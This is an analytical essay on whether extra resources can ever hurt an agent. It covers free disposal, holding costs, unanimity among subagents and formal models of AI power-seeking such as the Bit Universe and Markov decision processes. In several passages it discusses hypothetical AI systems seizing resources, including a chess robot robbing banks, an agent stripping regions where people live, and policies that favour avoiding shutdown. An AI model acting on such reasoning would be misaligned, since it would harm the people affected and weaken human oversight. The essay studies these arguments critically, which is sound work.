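# When more resources never hurt: free disposal, monotonicity and agreement among subagents

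## The claim that more resources never hurt

Writers on choice often assume that an agent cannot lose by owning more. An agent is anything that picks among options in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. With more resources, it can still do everything it could do before, because it can ignore the new ones, and perhaps it can now do something better. Economists have long relied on this reasoning. In the study of artificial intelligence, it supports a prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would all collect money, energy and computing power. It also seems to imply that people who want different things should at least agree to take more, since none of them would lose by it.

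Suppose a committee of two runs a town's charitable fund. One member wants to buy paintings and the other wants to build a hospital. A donor offers them two million pounds with no conditions, and both accept. It is hard to see why either would refuse. The member who wants paintings can reason that at worst the money will sit in the bank and leave the committee where it was, and at best it will buy a painting. The other member can reason the same way about a hospital ward. Neither needs to know how they will split the money, because even if they spend it all on paintings, the hospital will be no further off than before.

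Suppose the donor instead offers a derelict factory, also free. The roof leaks, there is solvent in the soil, and the law makes the owner pay to clear it. The site would give the members new options, such as a gallery or a ward. Yet either member might sensibly vote no, because the clearing bill would come out of the fund meant for everything else. The members' preferences haven't changed and the gift is still free to accept, but owning this one costs money.

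### Terms

A *resource* is anything an agent can hold that widens what it can bring about, such as money, energy, computing power or information. The *feasible set*, written F(r), is the collection of outcomes an agent can bring about with resources r. Before the donor called, the committee's feasible set might have contained a small watercolour and a first-aid post. With two million pounds more, it still contains both, along with many other outcomes. With the factory, it may contain a gallery but no longer the watercolour, because the clearing bill used up the money for it.

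The exact claim is that an agent's best attainable result never falls when its resources grow, a property called *monotonicity in resources*. If the resource is useful in at least some cases, this property makes taking it *weakly dominant* over refusing it, meaning that taking it is at least as good in every case and better in some. "Weakly" allows for ties, so the claim still holds if a committee never finds a use for its two million pounds and gains nothing.

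A *subagent* is a part of a larger agent that has its own goal and some say in what the whole does. Committee members and the departments of a firm are clear examples, and some theorists treat one person's competing motives the same way. Under a *unanimity rule*, a group makes a change only if no member is worse off by its own standards. If weak dominance holds for every member, so that taking the resource is at least as good for each as refusing it, then no member has grounds for a veto.

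How much agreement follows depends on whose goals count. The two committee members can agree to take the money because each happens to be served at least as well with it. Agreement across all goals, rather than within one group, is far more demanding, because every conceivable goal must be served at least as well after the acquisition as before. An ascetic who aims never to have owned anything would prevent this wider agreement, even if the money went straight back to the donor.

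### From "almost all goals" to "never"

Omohundro made an early version of the argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he said that systems would seek resources because space, time, free energy and matter help them do better at "almost all goals" (transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

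A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its search, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. So a goal that looks harmless gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro still qualified the claim, writing that better outcomes "can *usually* be achieved" with more resources (emphasis added).

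Omohundro's argument hardly covers subagents with goals of their own. He expected the chess robot to divide resources among its subsystems so that a little more would add equally to expected success in any of them. But the subsystems all serve a single utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, so they have nothing to disagree about. In the Memphis talk, he mentioned the harder case of conflicting subagents only in passing, observing that a collective agent often behaves irrationally because its parts conflict, even though each is rational on its own terms.

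Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the drives into a thesis called *instrumental convergence*, which is that very different final goals (things wanted for their own sake) give reason to pursue the same means. Later authors have differed over how many final goals the thesis covers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several versions, including some that cover "a wide range" of final goals and one that covers "almost any".

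Bostrom thought it quite wrong to expect a superintelligence without rivals to stop at some modest level of resources, even though people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status and friends. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and self-copying space probes would make distant resources very easy to collect. An agent that cared about only one small region of space could still use everything outside it to compute better plans for the region and build defences around it. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources for ever to recheck the count, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

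Bostrom took that condition seriously. Agents without an easy way to acquire resources may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. A latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. Where several powerful agents might exist, strategic considerations also matter, in ways that he said nobody yet fully understood.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote without hedging that resources "are never detrimental", because they can only add to an agent's freedom of action. They added that resources have positive value whenever the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. Together, these claims amount to weak dominance: having more resources is never worse and sometimes better. They built a formal model around the two claims, but trusted it only as far as such simple models apply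 to reality.

The claim that more resources are "never detrimental" is different from Omohundro and Bostrom's earlier claim that they help almost all goals. If a resource helps nineteen goals out of twenty and damages the twentieth, "almost all goals" is true and "never" is false. A resource could also damage no goal and help hardly any, in which case only "never" is true. The "almost all goals" claim may be enough to predict what a typical AI system will pursue. It is not enough for a group that decides by unanimity, because the twentieth goal may belong to a member with a vote.

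More recent statements restore the qualifications. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) wrote, "More resources do not automatically improve outcomes." They kept only a limited version of the claim, in which a wider choice cannot lower the best expected result if the agent's surroundings, objective and history are held fixed and every old option stays available, at its old value and without extra cost. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly cautions that assuming generic resources help with any end whatever "involves quite a bit of idealization". The idealization is no reason to discard the claim, since, as the same paper points out, game theorists learn a good deal from infinitely repeated games even though no real game repeats forever.

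### Four conditions

The idealization comes down to four conditions.

One condition for this claim is *free disposal*, which means that the agent can discard surplus resources or leave them idle at no cost, so everything it could do before remains possible. Money in a bank comes close to meeting this condition. An old car that no longer runs fails it if the scrapyard charges to tow it away and the council fines anyone who leaves it in the street. Information can fail it too, because its owner can usually decline to act on it but can't forget it at will, and Bostrom allowed that some agents may have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts. For example, a reader who wanted to be surprised by the ending of a novel can't choose to forget it after learning it early.

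Holding the resource must also have no *side effects*, meaning changes in the world, including in how other people act, that come from possessing the resource rather than using it. For example, a family that wins a lottery may be burgled even if it never spends the money, and giving the money away will not protect the family if the burglars heard about the win but not the donation. Knowledge can have side effects too. In standard models the value of information is never negative, but Bostrom noted that these models assume agents are not transparent to one another. If others can see what an agent knows, they may treat the agent differently because of it.

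The threat can also come from inside. Bostrom imagined a world government, unsure of its own stability, that declines to develop a technology with good uses because it would also make rebellion easier. The example is uncomfortable for an agent made of subagents, because the government has no outside enemy to fear and worries instead about what its own parts might do with the new capability.

Resources also have to be maintained. An empty house needs its roof mended and its pipes kept from freezing, even if no one ever sleeps there. Storage, upkeep and protection make up a resource's *holding cost*. Extra options also impose an *attention cost* on whoever has to choose, in time, computation or errors. Bostrom was considering both when he wrote that an agent might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence if these add to its storage or processing requirements. His example was the sea squirt,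 whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and digests part of its own brain.

Free disposal would remove much of this burden if it were also quick. An owner who can give the house away the day it arrives never pays for the roof. But the owner still has to notice the house and decide to get rid of it, which takes some attention.

The last condition is that whoever chooses can ignore unwanted options. A dieter with a full fridge may fail to do this even when the food is paid for, the fridge would be running anyway, no neighbour cares what is in it, and the bin is a step away. The dieter could still leave the cake alone but eats it, and would have done better with an empty fridge. The larger feasible set leads to a worse result because the dieter does not reliably pick the best option in it.

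An ideal chooser, unlike the dieter, can act as if it had never received the extra resource. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes this for free information, where an agent can always choose to do the same thing whatever it learns, and so keeps every prospect it had without the information. The argument that more resources never hurt depends on some such strategy being available. In a committee, it is also unclear who would carry it out. The member who wants a hospital can ignore the chance to buy paintings, but the committee may still buy them.

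### Getting a resource and having it

The claim that more resources never hurt is about having resources, so the expense of acquiring them is no objection to it. For example, gold is expensive to dig up, but this has no bearing on whether owning gold can make an agent worse off.

The costs of having a resource are those that would remain if it had turned up overnight, with no effort or payment by the agent. The guard on the vault is one such cost. The miner's wages would disappear, so they are a cost of getting the resource.

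Most of Bostrom's qualifications about resources concern acquiring them, namely the state of the technology, the price of a probe and the competitor who arrived first. His remarks on stored knowledge and on the nervous world government concern having them. Sienicki and Sienicki did not distinguish the two when they warned that acquisition may change the environment, take time or provoke responses. The time spent is a drawback of acquiring resources, but either acquiring or having them can provoke responses. If Omohundro's chess robot robs a bank, the police come after it because of the robbery. They would leave it alone if it had inherited the same sum, but thieves would be interested in the money in both cases.

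What an agent must give up to get resources still matters a great deal to the prediction that agents will *seek* them. That prediction requires both that having resources does no harm and that the agent gains more than it gives up to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted this. They argued that anyone who expects a powerful AI system with no interest in people to leave them alone has to show that the system would not gain more than it gave up by taking resources from the places where people live. Showing this would not refute the claim that having more resources is never detrimental.

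Loan repayments are a cost of getting the money, even though they come due after the borrower receives it, because the borrower agreed to them in exchange for the money and would owe nothing if the same sum had been a gift. The committee's factory was a gift, but its clearing bill is a cost of having it, because whoever owns the site must pay the bill, however they acquired the site.

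## The proof and the four assumptions it needs

Leaving aside what it costs to get a resource, it takes only a few lines to prove that having it never hurts. Let u be an agent's utility function, so that u(x) is higher the better outcome x serves the agent's goal. Let V(r) be the highest value of u over the feasible set F(r), which makes V(r) the best result the agent can attain with resources r. (Take F(r) to be finite and not empty, so that a highest value exists.)

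Suppose F(r) ⊆ F(r′), meaning that the agent can bring about with r′ anything it could bring about with r. Then V(r′) ≥ V(r). To see why, let x be the best outcome in F(r), so that u(x) = V(r). Since x is also in F(r′), the best outcome in F(r′) scores at least u(x). No step depends on what the agent wants, so the result holds for every goal.

The converse is also true. Suppose the agent could bring about some outcome x with r but cannot with r′. A goal with u(x) = 1 and u = 0 for every other outcome then has V(r) = 1 and V(r′) = 0. Losing a single outcome therefore leaves some goal worse off, however many others r′ adds. So r′ is at least as good as r for every goal exactly when every outcome feasible with r is still feasible with r′.

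Adding a third member to the charitable committee, who wants only one particular watercolour, illustrates both directions. At the start the committee can afford either that watercolour or a first-aid post. Two million pounds would add a gallery and a hospital ward to the options. The derelict factory would add the same two options, and the first-aid post could go in its gatehouse, but the cost of clearing the site would rule out the watercolour. Each row below lists one member's scores for the outcomes, in that member's own units.

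| Member's goal | Watercolour | First-aid post | Gallery | Ward | Best before | Best with the money | Best with the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Health care | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| That watercolour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The money lowers nobody's best result. The factory raises the best result for two members and lowers the third's from 10 to 0, so the original committee of two could accept it unanimously but the enlarged committee could not. A group can therefore still agree after losing an outcome, provided that each member's old favourite has a replacement at least as good by that member's standards. For the member who wants paintings, the gallery replaces the watercolour.

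The "best" columns show what each member could get if that member alone directed the committee, not what the committee will do.

### Where each condition enters

The proof has one step that could fail in practice, the step from "x was feasible with r" to "x is feasible with r′". An agent with r′ can still achieve x by throwing the surplus away, which requires free disposal, or by leaving it idle, which requires that holding it does no harm.

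Both ways of returning to r also require that holding the resource has no side effects, because F(r) depends only on the agent's resources. If other people respond to what the agent owns, the feasible set is F(r, b), where b is everyone else's behaviour. By the time the agent has gone from r to r′ and back, b may have changed, as it did for the burgled lottery winners. Wealth could also undermine the proof by changing the agent's own goal, because the proof uses the same u on both sides of the inequality.

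The last condition, that whoever chooses can ignore unwanted options, is used to conclude that the agent will actually do at least as well with more resources, not to prove that V(r′) ≥ V(r). The condition is needed because V(r′) is a maximum, and a chooser like the dieter may fall short of it. Having to attend to more options can cause problems at either step. Reading through them takes time, which may remove an outcome from F(r′). If the number of options causes a mistake, F(r′) is unchanged but the agent gets less than V(r′).

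### From outcomes to lotteries

Real agents can seldom choose an outcome with certainty, so Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* works with lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. L(r) is the set of lotteries open to an agent with resources r. The agent ranks them by expected utility, the average of u weighted by the probabilities. With three possible outcomes, the lotteries can be drawn as a triangle. Each corner is one outcome for certain, and each point inside is a lottery over the three.

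The proof of the theorem also works for lotteries if "lottery" replaces "outcome" throughout. The converse needs more work, because utilities are assigned to outcomes, so no agent can have the goal "this lottery and nothing else". For example, no expected-utility maximiser prefers a coin toss between a gallery and a ward to each of them on its own. The converse therefore depends on whether losing a lottery would make any expected-utility maximiser worse off.

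If the agent loses a lottery, some choice of utilities ranks that lottery above everything it still has. This follows from the hyperplane separation theorem. The agent can randomise between its strategies, so if two lotteries are open to it, every point on the straight line between them is open too. L(r) is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. If a convex region includes its own edge, one can always draw a straight line separating it from a point outside. (With four outcomes the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.) Lotteries with equal expected utility also lie along parallel straight lines, whose direction depends on the utilities of the outcomes. So one can choose utilities that make these lines parallel to the dividing line, with expected utility rising towards the lost lottery. The lost lottery then has higher expected utility than anything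 in L(r).

Tarsney applies this step to lotteries that an agent gains. His Proposition 1 concerns a "random agent", whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. If L(r) ⊆ L(r′), this agent is at least as likely to choose r′ as r. If L(r′) also contains a lottery that is not in L(r), the agent is more likely to choose r′ than r, though not certain to.

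For example, suppose a committee can have a gallery, a ward or any gamble between them, but never a library. New money adds a gamble with a 60% chance of a library and a 20% chance of each of the others. A member who scores the library 1 and the others 0 gains 0.6, and would still gain if each score shifted by less than 0.3. There is therefore a whole region of goals for which a member strictly prefers the money, and a randomly drawn goal has some chance of landing there. A member who scores the gallery 1 and the others 0 gains nothing and is indifferent, but no member would prefer to refuse the money, whatever their goal.

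Proposition 2 gives strict preference for almost every goal, but it also requires the old set to lie in the interior of the new one, so that the agent can move a little way in every direction from any lottery it had before. Suppose the committee's only prospect was a 40% chance of a gallery, a 40% chance of a ward and a 20% chance of neither, and that money lets it move five percentage points from any of these outcomes to any other. A member who scores them 1, 0.5 and 0 can raise their expected score from 0.6 to 0.65 by moving five points from "neither" to "gallery". Members with other goals can gain in a similar way, unless they score all three outcomes the same.

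A strict gain also makes an agent willing to take some risk to get it. That member would accept a risk of ending up with neither project in order to get the money, as long as the risk was below one in thirteen, since 12/13 × 0.65 = 0.6. We can't predict this for a particular agent from inclusion alone, because the agent might be indifferent and unwilling to risk anything.

The interior condition is very restrictive. If the agent could already rule out some outcome, its old lottery lies on an edge of the triangle, so no larger set can surround it. Proposition 2 therefore applies only to agents that could not rule out any outcome beforehand. Bostrom's paperclip maker might qualify because it is never sure of its count.

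The philosopher Gallow (2024), whom Tarsney quotes, criticised a similar notion of power on the grounds that results of this kind are close to tautologies, since an ability without costs cannot be a disadvantage. Tarsney defends them as useful idealisations, but grants that real choices almost always close off some possibilities as they open others. Gallow seems right about the theorem taken alone. We learn mostly from its converse, which lets us replace the vague question of whether resources are good for everyone with the definite question of whether something that was feasible no longer is.

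When each position lacks options that the other has, agents with different goals can disagree about which is better. One of Tarsney's examples, simplified to three outcomes, compares two positions. In the first, the agent rules out any one outcome and tosses a fair coin between the other two. In the second, it raises the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes and dreads the third gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. On a committee, these two agents would vote opposite ways without either making a mistake.

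### What counts as an outcome

The theorem covers every goal that can be defined over a given list of outcomes, so whether inclusion holds can depend on how finely the list divides them. Suppose each description includes what the agent owns. Before the gift, the committee could bring about "watercolour on the wall, two million pounds never received". Afterwards, the nearest it can come is "watercolour on the wall, two million pounds in the bank", or the same with the money sent back. Inclusion therefore fails even if disposal is free, and by the converse some goal, such as the ascetic's, will be worse served after the gift.

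Dropping ownership from the descriptions restores inclusion, but it also narrows the claim, because "every goal" now means every goal that doesn't depend on who owns what. This may be harmless for a particular group, since two outcomes can count as one if no member cares about the difference between them. But no merging is safe for all conceivable goals, because any difference could matter to some goal. Strictly speaking, then, agreement across all goals is impossible for any acquisition, and those who assert it must have a narrower class of goals in mind.

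Tarsney raises a related difficulty about agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Allowing for such agents would rule out results like Proposition 2, in which a random agent is certain to choose the larger set. He suggests that results like Proposition 1 might survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. That may reassure someone predicting an unknown agent's choices, but it doesn't help a committee that has a member with the aversion.

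### When disposal or holding costs something

Now let disposal and holding have a price. Write d for the cost of getting rid of the surplus and h for the cost of keeping it unused, both in units of u. An agent with r′ can discard the surplus and do what it would have done anyway, which yields V(r) − d. It can also keep the surplus idle, which yields V(r) − h. It will pick whichever is cheaper, and so

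V(r′) ≥ V(r) − min(d, h).

Suppose the member who wants paintings scores the committee's best option without the factory at 50. Paying a developer to take the factory would lower that score by 6, and fencing it off would lower it by 9, so this member can count on at least 44 with the factory. If a gallery on the site would score 58 after expenses, the member is 8 better off and votes yes. Suppose the member who wants a hospital has the same starting score and the same two ways to get rid of the factory, but scores the best use of the site at 40. This member's best option with the factory is to pay the developer, which scores 44, so the member is 6 worse off and votes no.

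If either upkeep or disposal is free, the full guarantee holds again. Otherwise timing matters, because upkeep usually recurs and disposal usually takes time. If fencing costs 2 a year, an owner who needs to hold the site for only two more years should leave it idle and pay 4. An owner with ten years ahead should pay the developer 6 at once. If the sale takes a year to arrange, that owner also pays 2 for fencing, which brings the total to 8 and lowers the guarantee to 42.

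Both costs are measured in each member's own units, so the same bill can mean a different cost for each member. A £60,000 fee might mean that one member loses a painting and another loses a few metres of corridor.

We can extend the bound to cover the remaining conditions. Let s be the most value the agent can lose to side effects, whether or not it keeps the resource. Let a be the value it loses by spending time and computation on the choice, and let e be the value it loses by failing to take its best option. If the agent would have chosen perfectly with r, its actual result with r′ is at least V(r) − min(d, h) − s − a − e. The agent loses only the smaller of d and h because it can choose between them. It can't choose among the other three losses, so the bound subtracts all of them.

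### Free disposal in economics

*Free Disposal* (Bergstrom, 2018) begins with a scene from *Through the Looking-Glass*. A sheep sells one egg for fivepence farthing and two for twopence, but anyone who buys two must eat both. Alice buys one because they might not be nice. If she could have left the second egg uneaten, buying two would have been better.

In economic theory, free disposal is the assumption that if a production plan is possible, so is any plan that uses more inputs or yields less output. For example, a bakery that can make ten loaves from five kilos of flour can also make ten loaves from seven, because it can discard the two spare kilos without effort. Border (2000) states this assumption in *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, in a version of a theorem from Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959).

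Debreu's theorem gives conditions for a Walrasian equilibrium, a set of prices at which every firm maximises its profit, every consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and supply equals demand for every good. In Border's outline of the proof, free disposal rules out negative prices, because a firm paid to take a good could take and destroy unlimited amounts of it for unlimited profit. Free disposal also makes supply equal demand. The central lemma gives prices at which demand never exceeds supply, but some goods may be left unsold. Those goods have a price of zero, so firms can destroy the surplus without losing profit. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, had already allowed for such surpluses by defining equilibrium so that prices are zero or more and supply can exceed demand wherever the price is zero.

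Free disposal is an assumption about technology, but it is easily confused with two assumptions about tastes. Preferences are *monotone* if people always prefer a bundle with more of any good in it. They are *locally non-satiated* if every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it, which may contain less of something. A household that likes bread and hates rubbish has locally non-satiated preferences, because a little more bread would always please it, but its preferences are not monotone. Its preferences also don't determine whether it can dump its rubbish for free. Border (2000), in *Brief Notes on the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model of an Economy*, lists free disposal under technology and non-satiation under tastes.

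The assumptions interact. If everybody's preferences are monotone, nobody wants to throw anything away. Yamazaki (2001), in *On a Problem of Proving the Existence of an Equilibrium*, points out that a theorist who assumes monotone preferences can't ask whether prices would coordinate supply and demand when disposal is costly. Free disposal also makes even a detested good harmless to its owner, by the inclusion theorem.

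Hart and Kuhn (1975), in *A Proof of the Existence of Equilibrium without the Free Disposal Assumption*, showed that an equilibrium can exist without free disposal. Bergstrom's *How to Discard Free Disposability* (1976) showed this without assuming monotone preferences or adding any new assumption. Without free disposal, prices may be negative, as Yamazaki explains for economies with finitely many agents. But Bergstrom notes that a good cannot have a negative price in equilibrium if it is harmless to some consumer who still wants other things, or if some firm can destroy any amount of it without using other inputs or producing anything noxious.

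Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2021), in *Walrasian equilibrium theory with and without free-disposal*, show that the result can fail with infinitely many agents. In one of their examples, each agent dislikes an unpleasant good less than the previous agent does, and the dislike shrinks towards zero. If agents are paid nothing to hold the good, nobody will hold any. If they are paid any amount, infinitely many of them want as much as they can take, so no price balances the market. The paper also explains why it matters which goods a theorist assumes can be freely disposed of. Surplus oxygen at a price of zero does no harm, but the paper calls treating carbon dioxide the same way "a recipe for accelerating climate change".

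Even when an equilibrium exists, more resources can still hurt. Suppose two households each own a loaf and a bag of rubbish, and there is no rubbish tip. The first would give up two loaves to be rid of a bag, and the second only half a loaf. The market balances when the price of a bag is minus half a loaf. The first household gives the second half a loaf to take its bag, and ends up with half a loaf and no rubbish. The second ends up with a loaf and a half and two bags, which together are worth half a loaf to it. Each household would have had the equivalent of a full loaf if its own bag had never existed. The negative price acts as the disposal cost d in the bound above, and each household loses exactly that amount.

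## Formal models of resource-seeking AI and where they assume the conditions

Economists state free disposal as an explicit assumption, so anyone can remove it and see what follows. In formal models of AI systems that gather resources, it is usually part of the rules for how resources behave, so readers have to look for it there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which is built around the claim that resources are never detrimental, is small enough to examine rule by rule.

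### Regions and resources

The model's universe consists of n regions, and time passes in steps. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent takes one action there. A region's next state depends only on its current state and that action, so one region can't affect another directly.

The agent also has a pool of resources, R(t) at step t, which may include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. It allocates some of the pool to the regions and holds back the rest. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. A space probe, for example, might open up actions in a region that the agent couldn't influence before. One action, halting, needs no resources, so the agent always has something it can do. After each step, every region gives back some resources, which may be more or less than the agent put in. If A(t) is everything the agent allocated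 and G(t) is everything the regions gave back, the new pool is

R(t + 1) = (R(t) − A(t)) ∪ G(t).

The part the agent held back, R(t) − A(t), carries over whole. Nothing spoils, and the agent pays no rent on it.

A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations up to the moment the agent halts. The agent judges a strategy only by the final state of the universe. Each region i has its own utility function Uᵢ, and total utility is the sum U = U₁ + … + Uₙ. The agent chooses an available strategy with the highest total.

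An agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ, the region's term in this sum, is the same whatever state the region ends up in. Such an agent has no interest in the region for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this definition to ask when a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone.

### Cheap lunches

They call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if every action in it gives back all the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at all. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is stricter than this example, because the resources must come back within each step. Panels that took a year to return the energy used to build them wouldn't qualify unless the whole year counted as one step.

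Lemma 1 concerns a strategy b that takes no new resources from region i. Suppose region i offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources b doesn't need elsewhere, and let c be b with the lunch added. Then c is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region i,

U(c) = U(b).

The proof applies the inclusion argument, F(r) ⊆ F(r′), at each time step. The lunch never shrinks the pool, so the agent always has at least what it would have had under b. It can make the same allocations to the other regions and hold back whatever is left over. The other regions then go through the same states as under b, and the agent doesn't care what happened in region i.

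Theorem 1 follows because c is optimal whenever b is, so at least one optimal strategy takes resources from region i. This makes it hard to rule out that the agent will strip the region, but the agent may also leave it alone.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent will take new resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let region i be such a region, and let V₀ be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without new resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions that is worth V₁. If V₁ > V₀, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i.

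Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about region i to some extent. If Δ is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility, then every optimal strategy still takes new resources from the region whenever

V₁ > V₀ + Δ.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. In each region and at each step, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end.

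A small example has two regions of four bits each. The garden has weight 1 and starts as 0000, and the quarry has weight 0 and starts as 1111. Without the quarry, the agent can score at most 2, by burning two garden bits and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns all four quarry bits instead, it can flip the whole garden and score 4. So V₀ is 2 and V₁ is 4, and by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy takes energy from the quarry.

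Suppose the agent also values the quarry, with weight w. The state of the quarry can change the agent's utility by up to 4w, so by Theorem 3 the agent will take energy from the quarry if 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < ½. The threshold is exact in this example. Below ½ the agent burns the entire quarry, and above ½ it leaves the quarry intact and scores 2 + 4w.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in one of the regions, and conclude that the agent would be unlikely to satisfy those people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model does not require a low weight on that region, since the designers choose the weight and could set it high.

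### Where the four conditions enter

Lemma 1 holds because the agent can leave any surplus in the pool without penalty, so the model needs no separate rule for throwing resources away. In the earlier bound, V(r′) ≥ V(r) − min(d, h), the holding cost h is zero, so the lemma holds for any disposal cost d.

The rule for how regions change also excludes side effects of holding resources. A burglar in region 4 could react to what the agent did there, but not to the size of the agent's pool or to what it had taken from region 7. The utility function leaves out the pool as well, so the model can't represent the ascetic who aims never to have owned anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions, whoever lives in the region. They hoped later work would deal with equally powerful agents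 competing for resources.

In the model, choosing takes no time or resources, however many strategies there are. With two regions of four bits, an eight-step plan allows up to about 2 × 10²² combinations of burning and flipping. A third region would multiply that number by about 150 billion, and the agent would still choose instantly. It would also choose correctly, because the model defines the agent as whatever takes the best feasible strategy. That definition includes the condition that whoever chooses can ignore unwanted options.

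Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that assuming exact maximisation is "tantamount to assuming that the system is more or less omniscient". They did not think their model could show when a particular *bounded* agent, one with limited time and computation, would begin to strip regions of resources. But they expected a powerful system that only approximated the maximum to act much like an exact maximiser, "if it could figure out how to do so".

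That seems reasonable for plainly useful resources, since a clever but limited planner can also see why it would want a solar panel. It helps less with surplus resources, where the planner may spend effort on options it would have done better without. They also suggested that bounded agents might have extra reasons to acquire resources, especially computing power. More computing power makes it easier to consider everything else.

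Their other reservation was that the agent stands outside the universe and acts on the regions without being in any of them. They could imitate death by putting the agent in a position where none of its actions had any effect, and faster thinking by letting it act more often, but they found these devices "somewhat ad hoc". The pool is also outside the universe. An agent made of ordinary matter would have to store its energy in one of the regions, which could leak, catch fire or attract thieves.

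### A Bit Universe that leaks

One change to the rules adds a holding cost. Suppose that when the agent halts, each unit of unspent energy turns one of the 1s in the garden into an X. Let the garden start as 0111, with weight 1, and the quarry as 1111, with weight 0.

The agent should still burn one quarry bit, because the energy will repair the garden's only 0 and raise the score from 3 to 4. If the agent starts from that full garden instead, Lemma 1 implies that it can burn another quarry bit, change nothing else, and still score 4. But under the new rule it scores 3, because it has a unit of energy with nothing to repair. Lemma 1 is therefore false in this universe. Its proof fails because the other regions no longer have to go through the same states as before, since what happens to the garden now depends on what is in the pool.

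But the agent can spend the unwanted unit on flipping another quarry bit, which it doesn't care about, and keep its score of 4. This is free disposal, and it makes the holding cost irrelevant, just as min(d, h) is zero when d is zero. To make surplus energy harmful, we have to block this route too, for instance by letting energy turn 0s into 1s but not 1s into 0s. The quarry has no 0s, so the agent then has nowhere to dump the surplus. The table gives the best score the agent can reach for each number of quarry bits it burns.

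| Quarry bits burned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspent energy does damage | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspent energy does damage, and the agent can't waste it | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row the agent still seeks resources, but it stops at one bit. If the garden had started full, the agent would have left the quarry alone, even though it is indifferent to the quarry and burning is a free lunch. So Theorem 1 fails as well. We can still predict that such an agent will take what it can use, but we can no longer claim that resources are never detrimental.

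A second subagent could make it possible to dispose of surplus again. Suppose it values an orchard that starts as 0000. The subagent that values the garden can now accept up to four surplus units without loss, as long as somebody spends them on the orchard. Their different goals make agreement easier here, because one subagent can use the other's surplus.

### Most goals, but not all

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which states an agent would probably prefer when we don't know its goal. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward for each state it visits, and may discount later rewards. Roughly, they define the *power* of a state as the best average reward an agent could get from there onwards, then averaged over many possible reward functions.

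In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Inside the left room it can stay in one spot, or alternate between that spot and another where it can't remain. Inside the right room it can stay in either of two spots. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a very patient agent can expect an average reward of ½ from shutting down, 7/12 from the left room and ⅔ from the right room. The last figure is the average of the larger of two draws.

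Their theorems don't depend on this way of drawing rewards. The right room contains a copy of everything the left room offers, under different labels. If a reward function makes the left room strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes the right room strictly better. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the right room as favour the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the position with more options can't lose, and it is what they mean by writing that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

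An option can be certain to win a vote even when support for it is far from unanimous. Suppose one door leads to shutdown and another to a choice between two rooms, and three committee members each care only about a different one of these three outcomes. Two of them prefer the door with the choice. The third wants shutdown and is right to vote against that door, because it doesn't lead there. Relabelling the outcomes makes the two doors comparable for someone who doesn't know the members' goals, but it doesn't help a member who knows them.

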